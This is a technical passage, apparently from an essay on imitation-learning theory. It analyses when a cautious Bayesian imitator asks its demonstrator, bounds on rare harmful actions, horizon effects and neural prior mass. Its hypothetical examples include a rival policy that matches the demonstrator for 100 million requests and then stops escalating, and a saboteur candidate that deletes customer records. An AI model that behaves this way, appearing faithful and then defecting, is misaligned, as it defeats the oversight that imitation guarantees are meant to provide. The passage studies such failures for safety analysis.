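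The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose the top set has two members that either escalate a request or answer it, and one escalates with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5. The imitator then escalates with probability 0.5, answers with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.3. It updates its posterior only when the demonstrator acts.

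As long as the demonstrator's policy is in the top set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that this policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are K actions, then

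expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ K · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

In the travel-agency problem, where clients quit if their recommendations clearly don't match their tastes, α was 10^(−14). The demonstrator's policy therefore leaves the top set with probability at most 5 × 10^(−9). In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The limit from Theorem 1 is about 2 × 10^50, which is far too large to explain why the imitator asked so rarely.

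The other theorems rely on the demonstrator's policy staying in the top set. Theorem 3 shows that the imitator's action probabilities then converge to the demonstrator's. Theorem 4 shows that the KL divergence between their trajectories, with the imitator's distribution first, grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps. Theorem 5 bounds the probability of an event under the imitator when the event is unlikely under the demonstrator. For the travel agency's settings and horizon, that bound is below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than e^(−6 × 10^19).

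All five theorems assume realizability (Assumption 1), so they don't apply when only a near-copy of the demonstrator has prior weight. We can still use Ville's inequality to derive what happens to the near-copy. The result derived below is not a published theorem.

### How long a near-copy stays in the top set

By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever having $100.

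Let M_k be the mixture's probability for the demonstrator's first k answers, divided by the demonstrator's own probability for them. This ratio starts at 1 and never rises on average, because the demonstrator's policy generates the answers. If that policy has prior weight w, its posterior weight after k answers is w/M_k. The posterior weight can fall to α only if M_k reaches w/α, which happens with probability at most α/w. A candidate with weight at least α is always in the top set, so this gives the guarantee in Theorem 2.

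Now suppose that the demonstrator's policy has no weight, but a near-copy has a prior weight of w_c. Let L_k be the near-copy's excess loss on the k answers. Its posterior weight is w_c · e^(−L_k) / M_k. Ville's inequality still applies to M_k, since it doesn't require the demonstrator's policy to be a candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the near-copy's posterior weight satisfies

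posterior weight ≥ δ · w_c · e^(−L_k) for every k.

If the near-copy is within ε of the demonstrator on every history, L_k is at most kε on average, so the guaranteed weight can decay like e^(−kε). (The average neighborhood isn't enough here, because the imitator asks its questions on histories that it has helped to produce.) The near-copy is typically safe for about

k = (1/ε) · ln( δ · w_c / α )

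questions, so a fixed α protects it only up to a horizon of order 1/ε. The horizon counts questions, and there may be many more steps than questions.

After that, the near-copy drops out only if candidates with more weight keep predicting better than it does. If one of them is a better copy, losing the near-copy may do no harm. The danger is a rival that predicts better for a long time and then behaves differently from the demonstrator.

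Suppose the near-copy escalates 79% of unusual help-desk requests, while the demonstrator escalates 80%. A rival with the same prior weight as the near-copy matches the demonstrator exactly for the first 100 million requests and never escalates anything after that. With α = 10^(−6), the near-copy stays in the top set until the rival has gained 13.8 nats on it, which takes about 45,000 answers at 0.0003 nats per answer. The two candidates disagree so little that the imitator asks the demonstrator about only 1% of unusual requests. Collecting those answers therefore takes about 4.5 million unusual requests, or nine million requests in total if half are unusual.

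From then on, the rival is alone in the top set. With no disagreement to ask about, the imitator stops asking, and its posterior never changes again. When the rival stops escalating, so does the imitator, and nothing corrects it. If the rival had changed its behavior while the near-copy was still in the top set, the imitator would have asked about 79% of unusual requests. If the demonstrator's exact policy had been a candidate with the same prior weight, the rival would never have gained posterior weight relative to it.

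Any rival that is closer to the demonstrator than the near-copy is has the same effect as an exact match, only more slowly. Lowering α helps very little. Reducing it from 10^(−6) to 10^(−12) makes the near-copy last twice as long, but raises the limit on questions in Theorem 1 by a factor of 10^18.

### A neighborhood of many light candidates

A large neighborhood mass may not help this imitator at all, because the top set depends on the weights of individual candidates. Suppose a billion near-copies share half the prior equally, so each has a weight of 5 × 10^(−10). One bad rival has a weight of 1/1,000, and the remaining prior weight is spread even more thinly. With α = 10^(−6), a candidate ranked below the rival needs a weight above 10^(−9) to enter the top set. None of the near-copies has that much, although together they have 500 times the rival's weight. The imitator follows the rival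 from the first step and never asks a question. A plain mixture with the same prior would have regret of at most ln 2 + nε.

Merging similar candidates before ranking them is one possible remedy. The mixture of a group of near-copies is itself a policy, with the whole group's prior mass. It may also accumulate excess loss more slowly than any single member. For example, a mixture of all escalation rates between 79% and 81%, with a uniform prior over them, learns the demonstrator's rate as the answers come in. Its expected excess loss is about 1 nat over 45,000 answers on unusual requests and about 6 nats over a billion, so with α = 10^(−6) it would typically last far longer than the 79% policy.

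This works because the group contains rates arbitrarily close to 80%. If every policy in the group differed from the demonstrator's in the same way, for example by never escalating a rare kind of request that she sometimes escalates, the mixture would have the same flaw and its error would keep accumulating. The designer also has to group the candidates before seeing how the demonstrator behaves, and the policies in a group have to be similar on every history. Otherwise, a policy that imitates her well only at first could be grouped with the near-copies.

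## What does the bound say about events when the imitator acts?

The neighborhood bound can limit the chance that an acting imitator causes something the demonstrator never causes, such as deleting a customer's records, but only if the divergence over the whole period is small, ideally well below 1 nat. An imitator can reach that level for one episode after enough training, but not for a lifetime of actions.

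Regret is the KL divergence between two distributions over whole interactions, P_d when the demonstrator acts and P_m when the mixture does. To act according to P_m, the imitator can draw one candidate policy at the start of the period, with probability equal to that policy's current weight, and follow it to the end. Ortega warns against treating the imitator's own actions as evidence about the demonstrator, and this procedure avoids doing so. An imitator that freezes its weights and draws a new candidate at every step produces a different distribution over interactions, which the bound doesn't cover.

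### From divergence to probability

Let D be KL(P_d || P_m) over the period in question. Suppose an event has probability p when the demonstrator acts and q when the imitator acts. Sorting all interactions into those with the event and those without it can only lower a KL divergence, a fact called the data processing inequality. Therefore

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ D.

If the demonstrator never causes the event, p is zero and the left side is −ln(1 − q), so

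q ≤ 1 − e^(−D).

The table also gives the limit for an event that the demonstrator causes in 1% of periods.

| Divergence D, in nats | Limit on q if p = 0 | Limit on q if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

No tighter limit follows from D alone. If an imitator deletes a customer's records with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps and otherwise matches the demonstrator, its divergence is 1.0 nat. Its chance of deleting any records is 63%, which equals the formula's upper limit.

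D limits the chance that the imitator reaches a history the demonstrator never reaches, even though the chain rule measures divergence only on the demonstrator's histories. To reach such a history, the imitator must first take an action that the demonstrator would never take at a point she does reach, and that action adds to D. Whatever the imitator does afterward adds nothing, so D doesn't limit how bad the departure will be.

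The limit is also weak for events that the demonstrator causes very rarely. If she causes an event once in a million periods and D is 0.01, the imitator may still cause it in about 1% of periods, which is 10,000 times as often.

Uniform noise keeps the candidates' divergences finite, but it is harmful when the imitator acts. With a noise level of 0.01 and two possible actions, every candidate has at least a 0.005 probability of taking a forbidden action whenever one is available. Over 1,000 such steps, the chance of at least one forbidden action is at least 99.3%.

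### A lifetime budget and a single episode

A lifetime regret bound of five million nats gives a limit of 1 − e^(−5,000,000), which differs from 100% only after more than two million decimal places. The travel-agency problem, with 531,441 candidates, has a bound of only 13.2 nats, but the limit is still 99.9998%.

With an exact-weight bound, D is at most −ln w(d), and the formula becomes q ≤ 1 − w(d), which is the probability of drawing a candidate other than the demonstrator's policy. An untrained imitator with 531,441 equally likely candidates will almost certainly draw a wrong one, and the bound allows for every wrong one to be disastrous.

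A lifetime bound does limit the average divergence per action while the demonstrator acts and the imitator only predicts. At each step, the divergence is at least the probability that the imitator gives to actions the demonstrator would never take, so a bound of five million nats over 2.5 billion actions limits that probability to 0.2% on average. But 0.2% of 2.5 billion is five million, so the bound doesn't rule out a great many disasters if the imitator takes over.

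The limit becomes useful for a single episode after training on many others, because the prior term is then divided by the number of training episodes. At 0.01 nats per episode, the imitator has at most a 1% chance of causing a given forbidden event in a new episode. (This is an average over training sets and over when training stops, like the divergence itself.)

If the imitator draws a new candidate for each episode, the divergences add, so a limit of 1% per episode becomes 63% over 100 episodes and 99.995% over 1,000. Keeping the total chance below 1% over a million episodes requires a divergence of about 10^(−8) nats per episode. In the earlier example with a negative log prior mass of 10^9 nats, a target of 0.01 nats required 2 × 10^11 training episodes. A target of 10^(−8) nats would require a million times as many, even if shrinking the radius by the same factor did not reduce the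 prior mass.

### The opposite direction

The divergence with the imitator first, KL(P_m || P_d), would give much stronger protection. It is infinite if the imitator gives any positive probability to an event that the demonstrator never causes, so any finite value, however large, rules out such events.

For events that are possible but rare under the demonstrator, the protection improves as the event gets rarer. If the demonstrator causes an event with probability e^(−1000), a reverse divergence of 5 nats limits the imitator's probability of causing it to at most about 0.5%, while a forward divergence of 5 nats allows a probability of up to 99.3%. For a one-in-a-million event and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the limits are 0.16% for reverse divergence and 1.0% for forward.

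Prior mass near the demonstrator can't guarantee a small reverse divergence. The proof of the neighborhood bound shows that the mixture's probability for an interaction is at least Prior(B) times the probability the nearby policies give it. This is a lower bound on the probability of things the demonstrator does, and it doesn't limit the probability of things she never does.

Even a very large prior weight on the demonstrator's exact policy doesn't make the reverse divergence finite. Suppose that policy has 99% of the weight and the other 1% is on a saboteur that deletes customer records on the first day. The forward divergence is at most 0.01 nats, and the imitator deletes records with probability 1%. The reverse divergence is infinite because the demonstrator never deletes them. To make it finite, the designer would have to remove the saboteur or prevent the imitator from following it.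 Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator does the latter, which is why their event bound can use the reverse divergence.

### Does error grow with the length of an episode?

Older results in imitation learning theory were pessimistic. According to Foster and colleagues, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator's losses can grow with the square of the horizon.

Suppose the demonstrator's policy is deterministic, and on her histories the imitator chooses wrongly at one step in 10,000. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation she never faced, and in the worst case it fails at every remaining step. The expected number of failed steps in an episode of H steps is then about H²/20,000, which is 0.5 when H is 100 and 50 when H is 1,000. Ross and Bagnell proved that this quadratic growth can occur in an environment with three states.

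Counting errors per step is part of the problem. If episodes last 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 10,000 could mean that one episode in 10,000 is wrong at every step, or that nearly one episode in ten contains a single mistake. The latter is much worse if the first mistake is fatal. Foster and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing whole episodes.

For a deterministic demonstrator, their argument uses the probability that the two policies ever disagree during an episode. This probability is the same whether the demonstrator acts and we check at each step what the imitator would have done, or the imitator acts and we check what the demonstrator would have done, because the two policies choose the same actions and see the same histories until they first disagree. A bound on the probability of disagreement when the demonstrator acts therefore also holds, unchanged, when the imitator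 acts.

This probability is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over episodes. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R, the imitator therefore loses at most 4R times that squared distance, with no separate factor for the horizon.

The argument fails for a random demonstrator, since two independent runs of the same random policy would disagree with each other. In that case, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for rewards in general, with a leading term proportional to the Hellinger distance itself instead of its square. Their proof also includes an inequality that works well for rare events:

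q ≤ 2p + squared Hellinger distance.

If the demonstrator never causes an event, a squared distance of 0.01 limits the imitator's probability of causing it to 1%, even if the demonstrator's policy is random.

When the class contains the demonstrator's policy, the earlier bound for the policy with the lowest log loss applies. In the travel-agency problem, about 3,600 training episodes of any length bring the squared distance below 0.01 with 99% confidence. But if the class allows a separate rule for every step, the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to the horizon H, and so does the number of episodes required.

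Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to imitate other networks with the same architecture, so that the class contained the demonstrator. They normalized the rewards so that longer episodes didn't count for more. The lost reward did not grow significantly with the horizon in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute the growth to the demonstrator, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

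### When the demonstrator is outside the class

The horizon-free guarantee doesn't cover a demonstrator outside the class. In that case, log loss can lead to a squared Hellinger distance of order min(1, ε²H), even when the best available value is ε². Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with only two candidates.

In a help-desk version of their example, each shift has 1,000 requests. One shift in 10,000 has a system outage, during which the worker escalates every request. On all other shifts she answers every request. About 46% of shifts are evening shifts without an outage.

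Candidate A matches her on every shift without an outage, but during an outage it escalates each request with only 1% probability. Candidate B matches her during outages and on day shifts, but on evening shifts it escalates the first request with 20% probability.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shifts with a wrong action | 0.01% | 9.2% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.097 |
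| KL divergence per shift, demonstrator first | 0.46 nats | 0.10 nats |

Log loss favors B, although B differs from the worker about 900 times as often as A does. In an outage, A loses ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, on each of the 1,000 requests, for a total of 4,605 nats. Averaged over 10,000 shifts, that is about 0.46 nats per shift, which is more than the 0.22 nats B loses on each evening shift. More data doesn't change the choice, because B's true average loss is lower.

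A Bayesian imitator that starts with equal weights on A and B favors A at first. A's log weight grows relative to B's by about 0.1 nats per shift until the first outage, which comes after 10,000 shifts on average. By then A leads by about 1,000 nats, but the outage lowers its log weight relative to B's by 4,605 nats. From then on the imitator almost always follows B and escalates wrongly on 9.2% of shifts.

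The neighborhood bound is not falsely reassuring here. The nearest policy in KL divergence is B, at 0.103 nats per shift, so the bound limits the chance of a wrong action to 9.8% once training has made the prior term negligible. Hellinger distance doesn't show whether B is the worse choice, because it counts a bad shift the same whether the worker makes one needless escalation or ignores a whole outage. If needless escalations are harmless and ignored outages are disastrous, the designer should prefer B.

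The factor of H comes from the relation between the two measures. If the demonstrator never gives an action more than W times the probability that a candidate gives it, then over an episode

KL divergence ≤ (2 + H ln W) × squared Hellinger distance.

A policy close in Hellinger distance can therefore be about H ln W times as far away in KL divergence. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log loss is worse by at most a factor of this order, times another factor that depends on the required confidence. If W is unbounded, no finite factor suffices, because a single action with probability zero can eliminate an otherwise excellent policy.

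The factor for confidence reflects bad luck in the training data. Suppose outages are so rare that only 5% of training sets contain one. A training set without an outage leads to A, but one with an outage may lead to B. As a remedy, Rohatgi and colleagues propose training on several separate parts of the data and then comparing the resulting policies using a criterion less sensitive to single episodes.

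### Can another training method avoid the factor?

The less sensitive criterion is the ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Baraud, Birgé and Sart developed. It compares policies in pairs. For each training episode, let x be the probability that the first policy gave to the demonstrator's actions, divided by the probability that the second gave them. The episode then contributes

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

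to the score against the first policy. This function always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator chooses the policy whose highest total score against any rival is lowest.

In the help-desk example, each outage adds only 1 point against A instead of 4,605 nats. Each evening shift subtracts about 0.056 points because A predicts the first answer better than B. Evening shifts are thousands of times as common as outages, so the estimator chooses A. In general, the estimator's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is at most a constant times that of the best policy in the class, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The horizon affects this bound only through the size of the class.

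Comparing a few policies this way is easy. For a large class, the estimator requires a search over pairs of policies, and its score doesn't split into a sum over steps, so Rohatgi and colleagues consider it impractical.

They also tried changing the log loss by mixing a little of the demonstrator's probabilities into each candidate's, so that no single action can add an unlimited amount to a candidate's loss. This removes the dependence on W but leaves a factor of roughly H. It also requires the demonstrator's probability for each action in the data. A large language model can supply these probabilities when engineers train a smaller model to imitate it, but a human can't.

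The proof that no sum of per-step losses can avoid the factor in general uses a guessing game. The context is a random string of H bits, and the demonstrator always plays the same secret string of H bits, whatever the context. For each step, the learner picks a rule that contains a guess at the whole secret string. The rule plays the bit its guess gives for that step, unless the context equals the guess, in which case it makes an error.

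The best policy uses the secret string as its guess at every step and fails only when the context equals that string, which has probability 2^(−H). But the learner has to choose its rule for each step before seeing the string's later bits. Its early guesses are almost certainly wrong about those bits, so it has to keep changing its guess. The number of different guesses it makes is proportional to H, and each one causes a failure in a different context.

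This result has limited practical meaning. With 20 steps, the best policy fails in about one in a million episodes, and the proof shows that the learner fails in at least about 2.4 in a million. The proof also assumes a class with a separate rule for each step, whereas a language model uses the same parameters at every step.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the obstacle is partly computational for one simple family of sequence models. These models generate each token using fixed features and learned weights, much like the last layer of a language model. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant or near-constant. When there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm that learns blocks of K steps at a time can reduce the factor to about H/K, but its running time grows exponentially with K.

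### Which kind of nearness is enough?

With the demonstrator first, squared Hellinger distance is never larger than KL divergence, and KL divergence is never larger than the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P_d || P_π) = Σ P_d(x)² / P_π(x) − 1,

where the sum runs over whole episodes. Foster and colleagues show that if some policy in the class is close in chi-squared divergence, log loss avoids the factor of H even though the class doesn't contain the demonstrator. In the help-desk example, B's chi-squared divergence is 0.12. A's is about 10^1996, because squaring the demonstrator's probability makes an outage even more costly than it is in KL divergence.

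Closeness in KL divergence is enough for a guarantee on average. An inequality in the proofs of Rohatgi and colleagues implies that, with M candidates and N training episodes, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

expected squared Hellinger distance ≤ KL(demonstrator || nearest candidate) + 2(ln M + 1)/N.

Here the KL divergence is over a whole episode.

In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) use KL divergence to measure how far both the nearest policy and the result are from the demonstrator. They show that the factor on the nearest policy's divergence no longer depends on H if no candidate's log loss exceeds the demonstrator's by more than a fixed amount on any action. This holds both for choosing the policy with the lowest log loss and for a Bayesian posterior. However, the term that shrinks with more data now grows in proportion to H. They prefer this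 trade because more data can reduce that term but not the error of the best available policy.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the factor of H is an artifact of using Hellinger distance. That is right if the goal is low log loss. But the factor is real if what matters is how often the imitator errs, because a policy that errs on 9.2% of shifts can have lower log loss than one that errs on 0.01%.

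A mixture of whole policies can also avoid the growing data term. Suppose two candidates differ only in how they handle outages, and the training data contain none. An imitator that picks the wrong candidate may lose thousands of nats in the first outage, while an equal-weight mixture loses at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, more than the right candidate.

| Method | What the class must provide | What the method guarantees |
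|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | Prior mass close in KL divergence | Small KL divergence, on average |
| Lowest log loss | The exact policy, or one close in chi-squared divergence | Small squared Hellinger distance |
| Lowest log loss, with W limited | A policy close in squared Hellinger distance | Squared Hellinger distance up to about H ln W times as large |
| ρ-estimator | A policy close in squared Hellinger distance | Squared Hellinger distance up to a constant times as large |

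Training rarely finds the exact minimum of the log loss, but *Learning When to Stop* (2026) shows that getting close is enough when the class contains the demonstrator. With high probability, every policy whose average log loss per episode is close to the minimum is also close to the demonstrator in squared Hellinger distance. The gap must be small when summed over the whole episode. A gap of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 steps, which is too large for the guarantee to be informative.

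When actions are continuous, like steering angles, two policies can choose nearly the same action in every situation and still be infinitely far apart in KL divergence, for example if one always steers at 10 degrees and the other at 10.1. Engineers often measure an imitator by the average distance between its actions and the demonstrator's, but a small average doesn't imply any of the kinds of nearness in the table. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which a smooth imitator's early error can grow by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a threshold. Over 100 steps, that would multiply the error by about 430.

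## How much prior mass do neural networks place near a demonstrator in theory?

The neighborhood bound takes the prior mass near the demonstrator as given. If the imitator's candidates are the possible weight settings of a neural network, that mass depends on the network's design and on the distribution of its random weights. Theoretical lower bounds on the mass imply that its negative log is at most a few dozen nats for each weight in some network that closely matches the demonstrator. For a human demonstrator, the negative log mass therefore depends mainly on how small such a network can be, which nobody knows.

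### From random weights to random policies

A neural network uses layers of units to turn a list of numbers describing the history into a score for each action. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A final step converts the scores into probabilities. With two actions, a single score s is enough. For example, the probability of escalating a help-desk request is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 1.39 means 80%.

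Choosing the weights at random therefore chooses a policy at random, and the resulting distribution over policies is the neural prior. If π_θ is the policy of a network with weights θ, the prior mass of a set B of policies is

Prior(B) = probability that π_θ is in B when θ is random.

Mathematicians call this the push-forward of the weight distribution.

Many weight settings give the same policy. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the policy unchanged, and so does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the policy. The prior mass near a policy includes all of these settings, so we can learn little about that mass from the probability density at any one of them.

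*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with computer programs. Suppose each candidate is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that takes ten bits, including the marker, leaves the other 990 free, so its prior mass is at least 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand, although each individual string has a probability of 2^(−1,000). The advantage disappears if the designer instead removes the bits after the marker and draws uniformly from the distinct programs. A uniform prior over parameters can thus favor simple policies strongly or not at all, depending on how the parameters encode them.

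### A lower bound from small intervals

Closeness in scores implies closeness in KL divergence. If two policies' scores for every action differ by at most δ on some history, then

KL ≤ δ²/2

on that history, however many actions there are. (The divergence equals half the variance of the score differences under a distribution between the two policies, and a quantity between −δ and δ has a variance of at most δ².) For a demonstrator who escalates 80% of unusual requests, an error of 0.1 in the score adds about 0.0008 nats per request. An error of 0.01 adds a hundredth of that.

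The standard lower bound on the mass takes three steps:

1. Find one weight setting whose scores are within δ/2 of the demonstrator's on every history.
2. Find the network's sensitivity V, such that moving every weight by at most r moves no score by more than Vr. With r = δ/(2V), every setting in which each weight is within r of the first setting has scores within δ of the demonstrator's.
3. Multiply the prior probabilities of these small intervals. If there are W independent weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, an interval of width 2r has probability r, and the mass is at least r^W. (An interval at the very edge of the range has half that probability.)

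A radius of ε nats per step allows δ = √(2ε), which gives

−ln Prior(B_ε) ≤ W · [ ln V + ½ ln(2/ε) ].

The guaranteed prior mass scales as ε^(W/2), as it does in a regular model with W parameters, so the best radius over n steps is ε = W/(2n).

Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, apply this argument to ReLU networks with inputs between 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1. To get the sensitivity, they add one to the number of units in each layer, including the input and output layers, multiply the results, and then multiply by the number of layers of weights. A network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and one output has about 21,400 weights and a sensitivity of about 9 × 10^7, whose natural logarithm is 18.3.

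If some setting of this network matches the demonstrator's score to within 0.0023 on every history, the neighborhood bound over a billion steps is about 533,000 nats, or 0.0005 nats per step. Almost three quarters of the total comes from the sensitivity, which is calculated as if every layer amplifies a change as much as it can. This bound includes only one region of weight space. Including the many equivalent regions produced by reordering the units in each hidden layer lowers it by only about 1,100 nats.

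Removing connections helps much more. Polson and Ročková use a spike-and-slab prior, which picks a random set of connections, draws their weights uniformly from −1 to 1 and sets all other weights to exactly zero. If 1,000 of the 21,400 connections were enough to match the demonstrator, identifying them would add about 4,000 nats to the bound, and the unused connections would add nothing more. The total bound over a billion steps would fall to about 30,000 nats.

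### Theorems for smooth targets

The interval argument assumes that some network is close to the demonstrator. Approximation theory shows that such a network exists if the demonstrator's score is a smooth function of a fixed number p of inputs. The parameter β measures how smooth the score is. With β = 1, the score changes at most in proportion to the change in the inputs, and with β = 2, the same is true of the score's slope.

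Approximating such a function to within δ takes roughly δ^(−p/β) weights. Ignoring logarithms, the prior cost is proportional to the number of weights, while the errors over n steps add about nδ² nats. The two terms balance when

δ ≈ n^(−β/(2β+p)), regret ≈ n^(p/(2β+p)).

Polson and Ročková prove that the posterior concentrates around the true function at this rate δ, up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best rate any method can guarantee. The neighborhood bound needs only the part of their proof about prior mass. They assume numerical outputs with Gaussian noise and a bounded true function with smoothness below p. Their first theorem requires the designer to know the smoothness to choose the network's width and number of connections. Their second removes this requirement by putting priors on both the width and the number of connections.

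Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, point out that spike-and-slab priors are slow to use because a computer has to search over patterns of connections. They prove similar results for networks that keep every connection. Their theorems cover any prior whose density is at least c^W wherever all W weights are between −κ and κ. Here κ can be any positive number, and the constant c may depend on κ but not on W. Independent standard Gaussian weights satisfy this condition, as do Laplace weights and many priors that first draw a random scale.

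Gaussian priors on the weights were difficult to handle because the approximating networks had large weights. For a weight between −1 and 1, the negative log density under a standard Gaussian is at most about 0.7 nats higher than under a uniform prior on that range. But for a weight of 10, it is about 50 nats higher than for a weight of zero. Earlier approximations by fully connected networks needed weights that grew without limit as the accuracy improved. Kong and Kim found an approximation of similar accuracy whose weights all stay below a fixed size.

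Earlier results without sparsity avoided the problem by changing the prior. *Adaptive variational Bayes* (Ohn and Lin, 2021), for example, used a uniform prior on the weights, but Kong and Kim object that its range has to grow with the sample size and is hard to choose for a particular dataset.

One of Kong and Kim's theorems covers yes-or-no outcomes, so it applies to a help-desk worker who either answers or escalates. It assumes that the requests are independent and that her score is smooth and bounded. The bound keeps her escalation rates away from 0 and 1. The network's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, and its width depends on how smooth the score is.

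Another theorem covers scores computed in stages, where each stage combines only a few earlier results. The rate then depends on the hardest stage instead of the total number of inputs. If the worker's score depends on 100 inputs with a smoothness of 1, the formula gives a regret of about 763,000 nats over a million requests, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is worse than flipping a coin for every prediction (at most 693,000). If each stage combines only three quantities with the same smoothness, the formula gives about 4,000 nats.

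When the smoothness is unknown, Kong and Kim put a prior on the width r, proportional to e^(−(ln n)^5 · r²). This prior gives the right rate in the limit, but it penalizes width extremely heavily at ordinary sample sizes. With n at a million requests, a width of 2 has e^(−1,500,000) times the prior weight of a width of 1. The negative log of that factor is more than twice the coin flipper's total loss.

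### Very wide networks and heavy tails

Engineers often use networks much wider than these theorems prescribe. Most of the extra units must then have little effect, while a few need large weights. A Gaussian prior handles this badly because a scale small enough to limit the effect of the unneeded units also makes large weights extremely improbable.

*Leveraging tails for adaptation* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2026) studies priors with heavier tails, whose density at a weight t is proportional to e^(−|t|^a/a). Setting a = 2 gives a Gaussian, and smaller values of a make large weights more probable. At a weight 1,000 times the prior's scale, the density relative to its peak is e^(−500,000) with a = 2, e^(−1,000) with a = 1 and about e^(−22) with a = 1/4.

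Agapiou and colleagues study a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which switch on at fixed, evenly spaced points. Only the output weights and a constant are random. They prove that with about as many units as data points, the parameter *a* set to 2/ln *n* and a sufficiently small scale, a fractional posterior concentrates at nearly the best possible rate for any smoothness up to 2, even if the designer doesn't know the smoothness. They expect the ordinary posterior to behave similarly but have not proved it for these networks.

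In simulations with a fixed rule for the scale, networks with Gaussian output weights had an average error of 0.86 with 400 data points and 0.90 with 4,000. With a = 1/4, the errors were 0.07 and 0.05. Tuning the scale to the known smoothness of the target reduced the Gaussian errors to 0.29 and 0.21, still about four times the errors with a = 1/4.

Deep networks with Gaussian weights may get some of the same benefit automatically. For a fixed input, the output of a unit at depth L has tails roughly like those of the prior with a = 2/L, so deeper units have heavier tails. But this is only an analogy, because the units in a deep network depend on one another. As of June 2026, Agapiou and colleagues knew of no concentration theorem for Gaussian networks that are both deep and much wider than necessary. Kong and Kim's Gaussian networks are deep, but their theorems restrict the width.

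### How often does a random wide network match a narrow one?

Buzaglo and colleagues make no smoothness assumptions. They suppose that a narrow teacher network produces the correct answers, and ask how often a wide student network with random weights gives exactly the same answers. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

A student with one hidden layer can match the teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and all the others have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units don't matter. Without constant terms, the student needs the right values for the incoming weights of the copied units and for the outgoing weights of all its hidden units. If it has D hidden units, the teacher has D* and there are p inputs, then

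−ln(probability of a match) ≤ (p · D* + D) · ln Q.

In deeper networks, many more weights must be zero, because the copied units in each layer must receive no input from the unneeded units in the layer before. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce the number of zeros needed by giving each unit a scale factor, as some common architectures do. Setting that factor to zero turns off the whole unit. The table shows the figures for 100 inputs, three hidden layers and 16 possible values per weight, when the teacher has 10 units in each hidden layer and the student has 1,000.

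| What has to take particular values | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| Every weight in the plain student | 5.8 million |
| Enough weights to match the teacher, plain student | 61,000 |
| The same, student with scale factors | 20,000 |
| Every weight in a network as narrow as the teacher | 3,400 |

With scale factors, a student 100 times as wide as the teacher has a bound on the negative log prior mass only about six times that of the narrow network. Buzaglo and colleagues show that such a bound limits the errors of a student drawn at random from those that fit the training data perfectly. If the bound is 20,000 nats, about two million independent training examples are enough to keep the student's error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence.

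Their teachers give deterministic yes-or-no answers, so the prior puts positive weight on exact matches and no neighborhood is needed. The counting also works for a network that converts its score into a probability, because the copied units reproduce the score. So if a teacher of this size is within ε nats per step of a help-desk worker, an imitator that averages over random students with scale factors has a regret of at most 20,000 + nε nats over n steps.

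The guarantee requires a suitable teacher to exist. For image recognition, Buzaglo and colleagues work backward from the error rate of an existing network. ResNet18, with an error rate of 30% on ImageNet, would fit their bound if a teacher with about 241,000 parameters could label the images perfectly. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, because training may fail to find it even if it does. A narrow, fully connected teacher is also limited in how it can use its inputs. With 100 inputs and 10 units in its first hidden layer, it can respond to only 10 weighted combinations of those inputs.

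They prove a similar result for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, provided the training inputs stay a minimum angle away from the boundaries where the teacher's units or its answer switch. For Gaussian inputs, that angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the result was no better than the one for discrete weights.

### When fewer parameters matter

The same redundancy affects how fast the mass shrinks with the radius. In a regular model, each policy corresponds to one parameter setting, and any small change in the parameters changes the policy. The mass then falls as ε^(W/2). Neural networks are singular models, in which some changes to the parameters have no effect. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give the general formula for the volume of parameter settings within ε of a target:

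volume ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1) as ε → 0.

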